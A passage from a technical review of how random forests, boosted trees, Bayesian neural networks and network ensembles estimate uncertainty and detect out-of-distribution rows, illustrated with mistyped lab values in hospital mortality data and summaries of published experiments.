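Shaker and Hüllermeier measured a forest's uncertainty in two ways. The first uses the entropy decomposition, with the trees as ensemble members. The second is based on relative likelihood. It uses the number of rows in each leaf and works even for a single tree.

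Suppose a leaf holds *a* deaths and *b* survivors, and let θ be a candidate value for the probability of death in that leaf. The relative likelihood compares how well θ explains these counts with how well the best value, *a*/(*a* + *b*), explains them:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{\theta^a(1-\theta)^b}{\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^a\left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^b}$$

It is 1 for the best value and close to 0 for values that the counts make implausible. The support for each outcome is then

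$$\pi_{\text{death}}=\max_\theta\min\big(R(\theta),\,2\theta-1\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{survival}}=\max_\theta\min\big(R(\theta),\,1-2\theta\big)$$

Death has strong support only if some value of θ is both plausible and well above 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two outcomes' supports, so it is high when the counts make values of θ well above and well below 0.5 both plausible. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support, so it is high when neither outcome has strong support.

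| Deaths in leaf | Survivors in leaf | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The first row is a limiting case, since a trained tree has no empty leaves. The last two rows show the main difference from entropy. Both leaves give a probability of 0.5, so their entropy is the same, but under relative likelihood, more of the uncertainty counts as ignorance when the leaf holds only ten patients. The forest's score is the average of its trees' scores.

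Shaker and Hüllermeier tested the measures by having each model abstain on its most uncertain rows, then plotting its accuracy on the rest against the share it rejected. They compared a forest of 50 trees with a DropConnect network, which randomly removes connections for each prediction, so its predictions vary between runs. The network had two layers of 32 units, and they used 50 runs per row as its ensemble.

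The reported results cover two small public data sets, spect and diabetes, and are averages over 100 random splits into training and test rows. Accuracy rose as the models rejected more rows, whether the score measured aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. There were no big differences between the forest and the network, and no systematic difference between the two kinds of measure. Other data sets gave very similar results.

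This supports forests as a low-compute alternative for deciding when to abstain. But the test rows came from the same tables as the training rows, so the experiment does not test OOD detection. Relative likelihood is weak there because it counts the training rows in a leaf regardless of whether the new row resembles them. A newborn who lands in a leaf with 50 adult deaths and no survivors would get an epistemic uncertainty near zero.

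### Values beyond the last split

In the earlier example, the lab value lies between 0 and 3 for every training patient. If a tree's highest split on that column is at 2.5, a patient's row follows the same path for any value above 2.5. The tree therefore makes the same prediction whether a nurse types 20, 200 or 20,000 instead of 2.

The same holds for the whole forest once the value exceeds the highest split on that column in every tree. Raising the value further can't change any score that depends only on which leaves the row reaches. This limits overconfidence compared with the rising ReLU network, which gave a probability of death close to 1 for a value of 20, because a leaf with eight deaths never gives more than 0.9. But a forest's uncertainty doesn't increase with distance from the training data either, so its uncertainty for distant rows depends on which training rows are in the edge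 leaves.

Two small forests of four trees show the possibilities for a mistyped row.

| Risk of death in the four edge leaves | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first forest, the trees split on different columns, so their edge leaves contain different patients and their predictions differ. Total uncertainty is almost at its maximum, and a doctor would get a warning. In the second, all the trees make the same prediction for an impossible row, so the epistemic term is zero. The remaining 0.47 bits is the ordinary uncertainty of a leaf with a few patients.

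The second case is likely when the column helps predict the outcome. If high values preceded death in the training data, most bootstrap samples will contain that pattern and most trees will learn it. If the column is only weakly related to the outcome, few trees will split on it, and the error will barely change the prediction or its uncertainty.

In *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (2022), Dey, LeVine and colleagues describe this as the forest's version of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. In both models the outermost regions extend to infinity, but a network applies a sloping function there and a forest applies a constant. In simulations with two features, they generated training data in a square from −1 to 1 and examined predictions in a square twice as wide. Both models were overconfident outside the training square.

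Their remedy, a kernel density forest, replaces each constant with a Gaussian curve fitted to the training rows of each class in that region. Training rows from other regions also contribute, in proportion to how many trees put them in the same leaf. The estimated density of every class then falls toward zero away from the data. There, a small constant added to each density dominates, and the predicted probabilities return to the overall class frequencies.

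Class frequencies are a reasonable prediction for an unknown patient, but they may not alert anyone that the patient is unknown. In the MIMIC-III group, where 13.23 percent of stays ended in death, such a model would assign a mistyped row an 87 percent chance of survival. A clinic that checked only the predicted probability could mistake this for a fairly confident prediction. The low density would be a clearer warning.

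A more thorough change is to make the trees account for a row's distance from the training data. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) uses trees in which each split applies only within the range of the training rows that reach it. A new row outside this range can branch off before the split, and is more likely to do so the farther it is from those training rows. The tree's prediction is a weighted average over all the places where the row could branch off. A row with a lab value of 20,000 would almost certainly branch off at the top, where the prediction is close to the model's prediction before training.

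*The Mondrian Process for Machine Learning* (2015) describes the same return to the prior in a regression model and contrasts it with the overconfident predictions of some other random forests. In regression experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that Mondrian forests estimated uncertainty better than ordinary forests when the test rows came from a different distribution. They note that earlier work on Mondrian forests for classification had measured only accuracy.

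However, Mondrian trees have a drawback for medical tables with many irrelevant measurements. They choose columns and thresholds at random, without regard to the outcomes, and favor columns with a wide range, so a useless column gets as many splits as a useful one with the same range. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues focused on data with a modest number of columns.

### Why boosting needs a different kind of ensemble

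Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence. If $F^{(t-1)}$ is the model after *t* − 1 trees, the next tree $h^{(t)}$ fits the direction in which that model's predictions should move to reduce the loss, and the update adds a small multiple of it:

$$F^{(t)}(x)=F^{(t-1)}(x)+\varepsilon\,h^{(t)}(x)$$

In a boosted model, each tree after the first corrects the trees before it and doesn't predict the outcome on its own. The spread among the trees therefore doesn't measure disagreement about a patient's outcome. For this reason, Malinin and colleagues treated a whole boosted model of a thousand trees as one ensemble member.

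They generated different members in two ways. Stochastic gradient boosting fits each tree to a random half of the training rows, so models with different random seeds come out different. This is simple, but nothing guarantees that the resulting models resemble samples from a posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting offers such a guarantee. It adds random noise to the targets that each tree fits and slightly shrinks the existing model at each step:

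$$F^{(t)}(x)=(1-\gamma\varepsilon)\,F^{(t-1)}(x)+\varepsilon\,h^{(t)}(x)$$

When noise and shrinkage are set according to the number of training rows, the models approach samples from a Bayesian posterior as the number of steps grows. In practice, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally well, so this convergence guarantee brought little visible benefit.

Ten models take ten times as much computation as one. To reduce this, Malinin and colleagues also tried the virtual ensemble, which takes its members from different stages of a single Langevin-boosted model. If the model has 1,000 trees, the members are the models after 550 trees, 600 trees and so on up to 1,000. Computing all their predictions takes no longer than computing the full model's prediction, which requires adding up the same trees. But any two members share at least 550 trees, so their predictions are strongly correlated.

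Two artificial data sets show where these ensembles work well. The first had 81 combinations of two categorical features with nine values each. Malinin and colleagues generated 1,000 training rows for each combination outside a heart-shaped region and none for those inside it. An ensemble of ten Langevin-boosted models had higher epistemic uncertainty inside the heart, which separated the two groups perfectly. The virtual ensemble also detected the whole region.

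The second data set had continuous features and three classes arranged in a spiral. Outside the training data, the ensemble members kept the predictions they made at its edge, as in the example of the mistyped lab value. Their thresholds also differed slightly near the boundaries between classes, which raised epistemic uncertainty there even though training data was plentiful. The ten-model ensemble could still distinguish most unfamiliar areas from class boundaries, but the virtual ensemble struggled to do so.

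Ensembles have an advantage with categorical data because the training rows may not constrain the prediction for a combination that never occurred, so the members can disagree about it. A continuous value beyond the training range falls into the trees' edge leaves, where the predictions are well supported by training rows. The members are therefore more likely to disagree about a patient with a familiar diagnosis in an unusual ward than about one whose record has a misplaced decimal point.

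In both artificial data sets, epistemic uncertainty was much smaller than aleatoric uncertainty, so total uncertainty mostly reflected noise. This helps explain why an ensemble can improve OOD detection without improving error detection.

### Tests on rows from unrelated tables

Malinin and colleagues ran the same OOD test on real tabular datasets, using boosted trees and plain random forests. They split one forest of 1,000 trees, each at most ten levels deep, into ten groups of 100 and treated each group as an ensemble member. The OOD inputs were rows from an unrelated dataset. The table below gives the AUROC for total uncertainty and then for epistemic uncertainty.

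| Data set | Ten boosted models | Virtual ensemble | One forest in ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.51 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.86 |
| Amazon | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Click | 0.64 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.71 / 0.81 |
| Internet | 0.69 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Appetency | 0.50 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.97 |
| Churn | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 |
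| Upselling | 0.60 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.90 |
| Kick | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.38 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.89 |
| Average | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.84 |

Epistemic uncertainty detected strange rows better than total uncertainty on every data set except Amazon, where it did worse for both kinds of boosted ensemble. On average, a single forest did as well as a virtual ensemble of boosted trees, and both did worse than ten full boosted models. Training ten separate forests instead of dividing one made almost no difference, as expected if the trees within a forest are already independent given the training data.

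The forest was less useful than the boosted ensemble for catching errors. On the 0-to-100 scale for ranking errors, its total uncertainty scored lower on seven of the eight data sets and higher only on Upselling. It scored 36 on Click, compared with 44 for the boosted ensemble, and 56 on Appetency, compared with 69. The ensemble's ten boosted models were hardly better than one, since a single model also scored 44 on Click and 69 on Appetency. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a boosted model already gets much of the benefit of averaging from its many trees.

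Results were less consistent when the models predicted numbers. In this setting, the variance of an ensemble's predictions measures its epistemic uncertainty. Ten boosted models had an AUROC of 1.00 on Energy and 0.45 on Kin8nm, a data set about a robot arm, and the forest had 1.00 and 0.48. The virtual ensemble scored only 0.32 on Energy, so it was typically more uncertain about familiar rows than strange ones. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the lack of categorical features made its members more alike.

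These results suggest that forests and boosted trees are fairly reliable at spotting rows from an unrelated table, as long as the score is disagreement. A later study, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025), found less reassuring results with the same kind of test. It used 23 tables of 74 to 4,898 rows, whose classes have a natural order, such as credit ratings from poor to excellent. Haas and Hüllermeier trained an ensemble of ten boosted models and an ensemble of multilayer perceptrons on each table.

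The strange rows came from Year MSD, a table of measurements of songs. Haas and Hüllermeier rescaled these numbers with the means and variances of the table under test, which does not keep them within that table's range. They tested several measures of uncertainty. With the standard entropy measures, the average AUROC across the 23 tables was:

| Ensemble | Aleatoric | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
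| Boosted trees | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Multilayer perceptrons | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The perceptrons' aleatoric score had an AUROC of 0.06, which means that the individual networks were almost always more certain about measurements of songs than about rows from the table they had trained on. On several tables the AUROC was 0.00. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts this behavior for inputs far from the training data. A plain network's softmax confidence would also have been higher for the songs almost every time.

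Disagreement between the networks recovered much of the signal, since networks that are all nearly certain can still predict different classes. Epistemic uncertainty was the best of the three scores on all 23 tables for the perceptrons, but on only 16 for the boosted trees. Even the best score could still perform poorly, and the average does not show the large differences between tables.

| Data set | Trees, aleatoric | Trees, total | Trees, epistemic | Perceptrons, epistemic |
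|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Wine | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| New Thyroid | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| ESL | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Machine CPU | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC below 0.5 on five tables for the perceptrons and on three for the trees. On New Thyroid, the trees detected nearly all the strange rows, while the perceptrons tended to disagree less on strange rows than on ordinary ones. On Wisconsin Breast Cancer, the perceptrons' disagreement detected the strange rows but the trees' did not. Some of these scores varied widely across the ten repetitions. On the SWD table, the perceptrons' AUROC was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

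Haas and Hüllermeier explain the trees' results by noting that trees don't extrapolate, so a row unlike the training data still ends up in an existing leaf. If that leaf contains a mixture of classes, the row gets high aleatoric uncertainty, and total uncertainty can detect it even when the ensemble members agree.

This fits New Thyroid and Wisconsin Breast Cancer, but not the study as a whole. The trees' aleatoric AUROC was below 0.5 on seven of the 23 tables, including ESL, where it was 0.08. On those tables, strange rows mostly landed in leaves with less mixed classes than familiar rows did. Whether an edge leaf is mixed depends on the outcomes of the most extreme training rows. If extreme values go with clear-cut outcomes, as they often do in medicine, the edge leaves will be confident.

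The best measure also depended on the purpose. Haas and Hüllermeier found that a variance-based measure that accounts for the order of the classes worked best for catching errors, since confusing "poor" with "excellent" is worse than confusing "poor" with "fair". Entropy worked better than variance for detecting strange rows.

### Confidence intervals and neighbors in the forest

Statisticians have also long measured a forest's uncertainty by estimating how much its prediction would change with a different training sample. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) does this with the jackknife, a classical method that measures the effect of leaving out one row at a time. This takes little extra computation in a forest because each tree's bootstrap sample already omits some rows. The trees trained without a given patient show what the prediction would be without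 that patient.

A variant, the infinitesimal jackknife, uses how often each row appears in each bootstrap sample. If $N_i$ is the number of times row *i* appears and $t(x)$ is a tree's prediction for patient *x*, the estimated variance of the forest's prediction is

$$\hat V(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}\big(N_i,\,t(x)\big)^2$$

The covariance is taken across the trees. If trees trained on extra copies of one patient predict a much higher risk than the other trees, the forest's prediction depends heavily on that patient and has high variance.

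With few trees, random variation between them distorts this estimate. Wager and colleagues showed that direct versions of both methods need a number of trees proportional to $n^{1.5}$ for *n* training rows, and derived corrected versions that need a number proportional to *n*. At 10,000 rows, the corrected versions need a hundredth as many trees if the constants are similar. The jackknife needs 1.7 times as many trees as the infinitesimal jackknife for the same accuracy.

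A narrow confidence interval means that the forest would predict nearly the same risk if it were retrained on a new sample of similar data. It doesn't mean that the risk applies to a particular patient. If every tree's last split on a lab value is below 20, $t(x)$ is the same at 20 and 20,000, and so is the interval.

Other methods assess a prediction using the training patients that contributed to it. A forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, and the weights, called proximities, reflect how often each training patient shares a leaf with the new patient. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, used these weights to estimate how well the forest had predicted a patient's nearest neighbors. This requires no extra data, because each training patient is out-of-bag for some trees, meaning that the patient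 was not in their bootstrap samples.

Their simplest trust score for a new row *x* is

$$\mathcal T(x)=\sum_j w_j(x)\,\mathbf 1\big[\text{the out-of-bag prediction for row } j \text{ was right}\big]$$

where $w_j(x)$ is the proximity of training row *j*, and the weights add up to 1. If a patient has three neighbors with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forest was right about the first and third, the trust score is 0.7. The second score, which they call conformity, compares a row's strongest proximities to one class with its strongest proximities to all the others.

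Rhodes and colleagues tested the scores on 72 classification data sets. They rejected the least trusted rows, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over all rejection rates, so a perfect result would be 1.

| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Conformity, new version | 0.965 |
| Conformity, older version | 0.964 |
| Accuracy on neighbors | 0.932 |
| Gap between the two highest class probabilities | 0.929 |
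| Agreement among the trees | 0.730 |

When there are two classes, the gap in class probabilities carries the same information as the forest's confidence. Neighborhood accuracy was only slightly better than this gap, and the new version of conformity improved on the older one by 0.001. Agreement among trees did poorly, which suggests that the share of trees that favor an answer can be a weak guide to errors, even though the averaged probabilities from the same trees work well.

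For numerical outcomes, Rhodes and colleagues built prediction intervals from the forest's errors on nearby training rows. An earlier method used the errors on all training rows, so all its intervals have the same width. Quantile regression forests take the interval from the outcomes stored in the leaves. On 35 data sets, the intervals based on nearby rows scored best on a measure that rewards both narrow intervals and correct coverage, with 1.97 compared with 1.85 for the earlier method and 1.76 for quantile regression forests.

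However, that measure penalizes missed outcomes only lightly. If a 95 percent interval covers 85 percent of patients, it misses three times as many as it should, but its score falls by just 9 percent.

Both the trust scores and the intervals depend on new rows coming from the same source as the training rows. If a forest is trained only on adults, a newborn's neighbors will be adults, and the forest's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on the newborn. Proximities depend only on shared leaves, so they don't change as a value moves further beyond the last split.

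Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used this insensitivity to detect unfamiliar data. Rows far outside the training range in many columns tend to land in the same edge leaves, while familiar rows spread over many leaves. The method measures the distance between two new rows as the fraction of trees in which they land in different leaves. It treats a low average distance from the other new rows as a sign of unfamiliar data. In tests with three tables about bank marketing, diabetes and electricity, each serving in turn as the unfamiliar data for the others, the AUROC was at least 0.999.

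Their theory explains why new rows end up in the same leaf, but one theorem is too broad. According to it, any two new rows reach the same leaf in every tree if a convex region containing all the new data doesn't overlap a convex region containing all the training data. Suppose a faulty machine multiplies one lab value by 1,000 for every patient. The two regions no longer overlap, but a split on age still separates the young patients from the old ones. The theorem would have to assume that the new rows fall on the same side of every split, which a single corrupted column doesn't ensure.

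For evenly distributed data that shift in every column by a fraction *s* of the training range, Shen and colleagues calculate an expected distance of

$$1-s^{2d}$$

where *d* is the number of columns. If the shift is half the range, the distance is 0.75 with one column but 0.999999 with ten. Since familiar rows also have distances near 1, the difference becomes very hard to detect, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

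The detector also works only when several strange rows appear at once. A hospital that switched to a faulty machine would produce a batch of such rows, which might land in the same leaves. A single mistyped record among a hundred ordinary ones has no similar rows to share its leaves with, so its average distance from the others stays high and the detector classifies it as familiar.

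## Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks

A random forest has many trees to compare, but training an ordinary neural network produces only one set of weights, even when many others fit the training data equally well. In the earlier example, the rising, flat and falling networks agreed on every patient with a lab value between 0 and 3 but differed sharply on a mistyped value of 20. Bayesian methods average over such networks instead of choosing one.

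Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and *D* for the training data. The Bayesian prediction for a row *x* is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

The first factor is the prediction of the network with weights θ. The second is the posterior probability of θ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing any data) times the probability of the training labels given θ.

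Suppose the three networks were the only candidates. They fit the training labels equally well, so their posterior probabilities depend only on the prior. If the prior gives them equal probability, the average risk at *x* = 20 is 0.66 and the epistemic term is 0.86 bits, which is a clear warning. But weight decay corresponds to a prior that gives small weights higher probability. Under a normal prior on *w* with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rising network gets 75 percent of the posterior and the falling one gets 1 percent. The average risk is then 0.98 and the epistemic term drops to 0.07 bits with the same data, so the warning depends on the prior.

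A real network may have thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can compute the integral or the posterior exactly. Ulmer and Cinà describe the usual remedy, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*, draws *K* sets of weights from it and averages their predictions:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\theta^{(k)}),\qquad \theta^{(k)}\sim q(\theta)$$

An ensemble uses the same average, with separately trained networks in place of the draws.

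### Where the members come from

Bayes by Backprop gives every weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Training adjusts these to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the prior. The second rewards weights that fit the data. The standard version treats the weights as independent and centers *q* on a single solution, so it can miss very different networks that fit equally well.

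Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at prediction time, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The spread of the predictions depends directly on the dropout rate, which the user chooses.

A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and the networks can reach quite different solutions. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between the uncertainty that comes from the training procedure and the uncertainty that comes from having one particular data set, and argue that many methods capture only one of the two. An ensemble that varies only the starting weights doesn't show how predictions would change if the networks were trained on a different sample.

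A bootstrapped ensemble adds that variation by drawing a new sample of rows for each network, as a random forest does for each tree. However, each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct rows. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites several studies in which this resampling harmed ensembles of large networks, although it almost always helps simpler models.

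An anchored ensemble draws anchor weights from the prior for each network and penalizes the distance from those anchors, whereas ordinary weight decay penalizes the distance from zero. The difference matters for weights that the training data don't determine, such as *w* in the example. Weight decay pulls *w* to zero in every member, so they all become rising networks. With anchors, each member keeps its own value of *w*, and the ensemble can contain rising and falling networks. Young (2026) notes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that earlier work showed ensemble members become true posterior samples if their starting weights come from the prior and the training is anchored.

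| Method | What varies between members | Training | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Random draws of every weight | One network, two parameters per weight | One per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One network | One per random pattern |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of the rows | One network per member | One per member |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | The same, plus the sample of rows | One network per member | One per member |
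| Anchored ensemble | Starting weights and anchors | One network per member | One per member |

Grefsrud and colleagues used 20 networks for their ensemble and 200 passes for dropout. Using 5 to 50 networks, or 50 and 500 passes, made no significant difference, so a user can't expect to increase disagreement by adding networks.

### When disagreement rises away from the data

The result for single ReLU networks applies to each member of an ensemble. As one feature grows, a member's probability of death tends to 0 or 1, apart from ties. Far enough from the data, every member's probability is close to 0 or 1, so the aleatoric term is close to zero. The ensemble's predicted probability of death is then about the share of members that predict death.

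| Members that predict death, out of ten | Average risk | Total and epistemic uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

How much the members disagree about a value outside the training range depends on their slopes there. If the risk of death clearly rises with a lab value near the top of the range, all the members are likely to learn an upward slope and continue it. Their predictions then agree for a mistyped value, however absurd. If the data don't determine the slope, it depends on the starting weights or anchors, and the members may disagree. An ensemble of networks therefore has the same weakness as a forest, in that errors in the most predictive columns are the least likely to cause disagreement.

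Dropout can also leave a network almost certain of its prediction at large inputs. Suppose 100 equal units, instead of one, produce the upward slope of the rising network, and the dropout rate is 0.3. At *x* = 2 the logit is about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes. At *x* = 20 it is about 29, with a standard deviation of 2. The random variation grows with the logit, so it almost never changes the predicted class, and at *x* = 20 every pass predicts death with near certainty.

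Ulmer and Cinà proved a general result about such scores. Their Theorem 1 considers *K* ReLU networks and a row in which one feature grows while the others stay fixed. As before, let *V* be the matrix of slopes in the region where the row ends up, which now differs from network to network. If none of these matrices has a zero entry, four uncertainty scores all converge to fixed values:

- the maximum softmax probability
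- the class variance, which is the variance of each class's probability across the networks, averaged over the classes
- the predictive entropy
- the mutual information

Each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so the average of the predictions does too, as does any score computed from them.

The theorem doesn't determine the fixed value. If five of ten members predict death and five predict survival, the mutual information settles at one bit, its maximum with two classes, and a hospital could detect every such row with a simple threshold. The theorem does rule out a score that keeps rising with distance, so a value a thousand times too large may score no higher than one a hundred times too large. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs, but that conclusion also requires evidence that the fixed values are often low.

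In plots of the two interlocking crescents, a plain ensemble scored by class variance and a dropout network scored by mutual information both had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent for an anchored ensemble. Mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be. The paper suggests that dropout explores one solution, whereas ensemble members often spread over several. It also accepts that a sufficiently diverse ensemble could in theory detect OOD inputs, though ensembles often fail to do so in experiments on real data.

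### How a Gaussian posterior limits confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that placing a Gaussian distribution over the weights of a two-class ReLU network prevents it from becoming fully confident far from the data. They also proved that doing this for the last layer alone is enough.

Let φ be the outputs of the last hidden layer, and let the weights of the final layer have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit then has mean $m=\mu^\top\varphi$ and variance $v=\varphi^\top\Sigma\varphi$. The average of the sigmoid over this distribution has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

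$$p\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Variance in the logit pulls the probability toward 0.5. Far from the data, ReLU outputs grow in proportion to the distance *d*, so the logit's mean *m* grows like *d* and its variance *v* grows like *d*². The square root in the denominator then grows as fast as the numerator, so their ratio levels off. The table compares a plain network with logit 2*d* to two Gaussian versions with the same mean.

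| Distance *d* | Plain network | *v* = *d*² | *v* = 4*d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 (to 80 decimal places) | 0.96 | 0.83 |

This is compatible with Theorem 1. Far from the data, almost every network drawn from the Gaussian gives one class a probability near 1, and the limit reflects the share of draws that predict each class. When *v* = *d*², the exact share is 0.977, so the approximation of 0.96 is slightly too low. Confidence levels off below 1 as distance grows. In both Gaussian columns, it is higher at *d* = 100 than at *d* = 1, so a limit on confidence doesn't by itself ensure lower confidence for an unfamiliar row than for a familiar one.

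Kristiadi and colleagues' bound on the confidence in the limit, for the last-layer version, is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. If the training data determine the weights precisely, this eigenvalue is small and the bound is very close to 1.

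In the rising network, confidence far from the data depends heavily on Σ. Suppose the network's weight of 1.5 has a standard deviation of 0.3, and ignore uncertainty in the constant. The mistyped value of 20 then gets a risk of 0.9994, compared with 0.955 for a patient at the top of the training range. Now suppose the network also has the unit max(0, *x* − 3), with a mean weight of zero. That unit was off for every training patient, so its weight keeps the prior's standard deviation, say 1, and the risk at 20 falls to 0.93. Units that never switched on during training can therefore lower confidence far from the data, but the prediction for the mistyped row is still more confident than the one for a typical patient with a value of 2.

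Kristiadi and colleagues mainly used the Laplace approximation to obtain the Gaussian. It centers the distribution on the trained weights and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them, so a weight that can change without much effect on the loss gets a large variance. It needs no retraining and, when combined with the approximation described earlier, leaves every two-class prediction on the same side of 0.5. On a standard set of object photographs, the last-layer version took 23 seconds to fit. It took 1.7 seconds to predict the whole test set, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 151 for one of the versions that cover all layers.

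The last-layer method was tested on four two-class image tasks, with noise images multiplied by 100 as the out-of-distribution inputs. Its AUROCs were between 0.94 and 1.00, compared with 0.00 to 0.51 for the plain networks. This success is limited because the prior variance was chosen partly by checking that it gave low confidence on noise images, which resembles the test. Average confidence on ordinary images also fell, from 96 to 76 percent on one pair of object classes.

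With more than two classes, their theorem does not apply, and the results were less consistent. On images of the ten handwritten digits, with noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method was 99.9 percent confident and had an AUROC of 0.10. The slower version, which covers all layers, had an AUROC of 0.97. For networks trained on photographs of objects, the last-layer method detected the same kind of noise perfectly, but on photographs of house numbers it raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. The method helped most with huge values, like those a misplaced decimal point can produce, and made little difference for inputs in the normal range.

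### Six methods tested against known probabilities

The synthetic data of Grefsrud and colleagues allow a comparison of these methods with alternatives that handle distance differently. Each of their two main data sets has two continuous features and two equally common, heavily overlapping classes. The probability of each class depends only on a point's distance from the center. Even the best possible classifier would be right only about 74 percent of the time. The researchers trained on 250 to 10,000 points, nearly all within a distance of about 30, then tested at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted probability.

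Besides an ordinary ensemble and a dropout network, they tested four other methods:

- **Conflictual loss** trains an ensemble in which equal numbers of networks have a built-in bias toward each class.
- **Evidential deep learning** trains one network to output a whole distribution over the class probabilities.
- **A Gaussian process** averages over smooth functions and returns to its prior far from the data.
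- **A Dirichlet process mixture model** describes the density of the features and classes together as a mixture of simple distributions.

| Method | Probability of class 1 far from the data | Uncertainty far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network ensemble | Near 1 | Near 0, with one noisy exception |
| Conflictual loss | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | Near 1, or noisy around 0.9 | Near 0 in most cases |
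| Monte Carlo dropout | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Gaussian process | Near 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Near 0.5 with little data, then closer to 1 | High |

The four deep-learning methods failed despite their very different designs. A likely reason is that one class is more common at the outer edge of the data, so all the networks learn to favor it farther from the data and keep agreeing at any distance. The exception was an ensemble trained on 5,000 points, whose members happened to disagree.

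Grefsrud and colleagues also gave both classes the same distribution, so there was no real trend to extrapolate and the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from the ordinary ensemble, conflictual loss and dropout varied greatly with the training settings and the direction from the center. Evidential deep learning could give 0.5, but with an uncertainty close to zero, so its score didn't show that the points were unfamiliar. The Gaussian process also gave about 0.5, but with more data, its fitted settings reduced its uncertainty to almost zero everywhere. Only the Dirichlet process mixture gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

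That model also has drawbacks. It needs long simulations, and on the main data sets its probabilities for far-away points drifted toward 1 as the training data grew. The paper suggests this may be a numerical problem.

Changing the networks didn't reliably help. Among ensembles trained with 81 combinations of settings, those with high uncertainty far from the data tended to fit the familiar data worse. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a bounded function, lowered the predicted probabilities far from the data to about 0.8. On one data set, ensembles trained on at least 1,000 points also became more uncertain with distance, but on the other they didn't. The paper cautions against generalizing beyond its data sets, which have only two features, far fewer than a patient's record. Still, the failures occurred on a simple problem with plenty of training data.

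### Does disagreement shrink in larger networks?

Ensemble members may also agree because they are large. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) first showed this for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. He divided 24 networks trained on object photographs into groups and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from 1 network to 12, the disagreement shrank, because averages vary less than individual predictions. The AUROC on photographs of house numbers also slowly declined.

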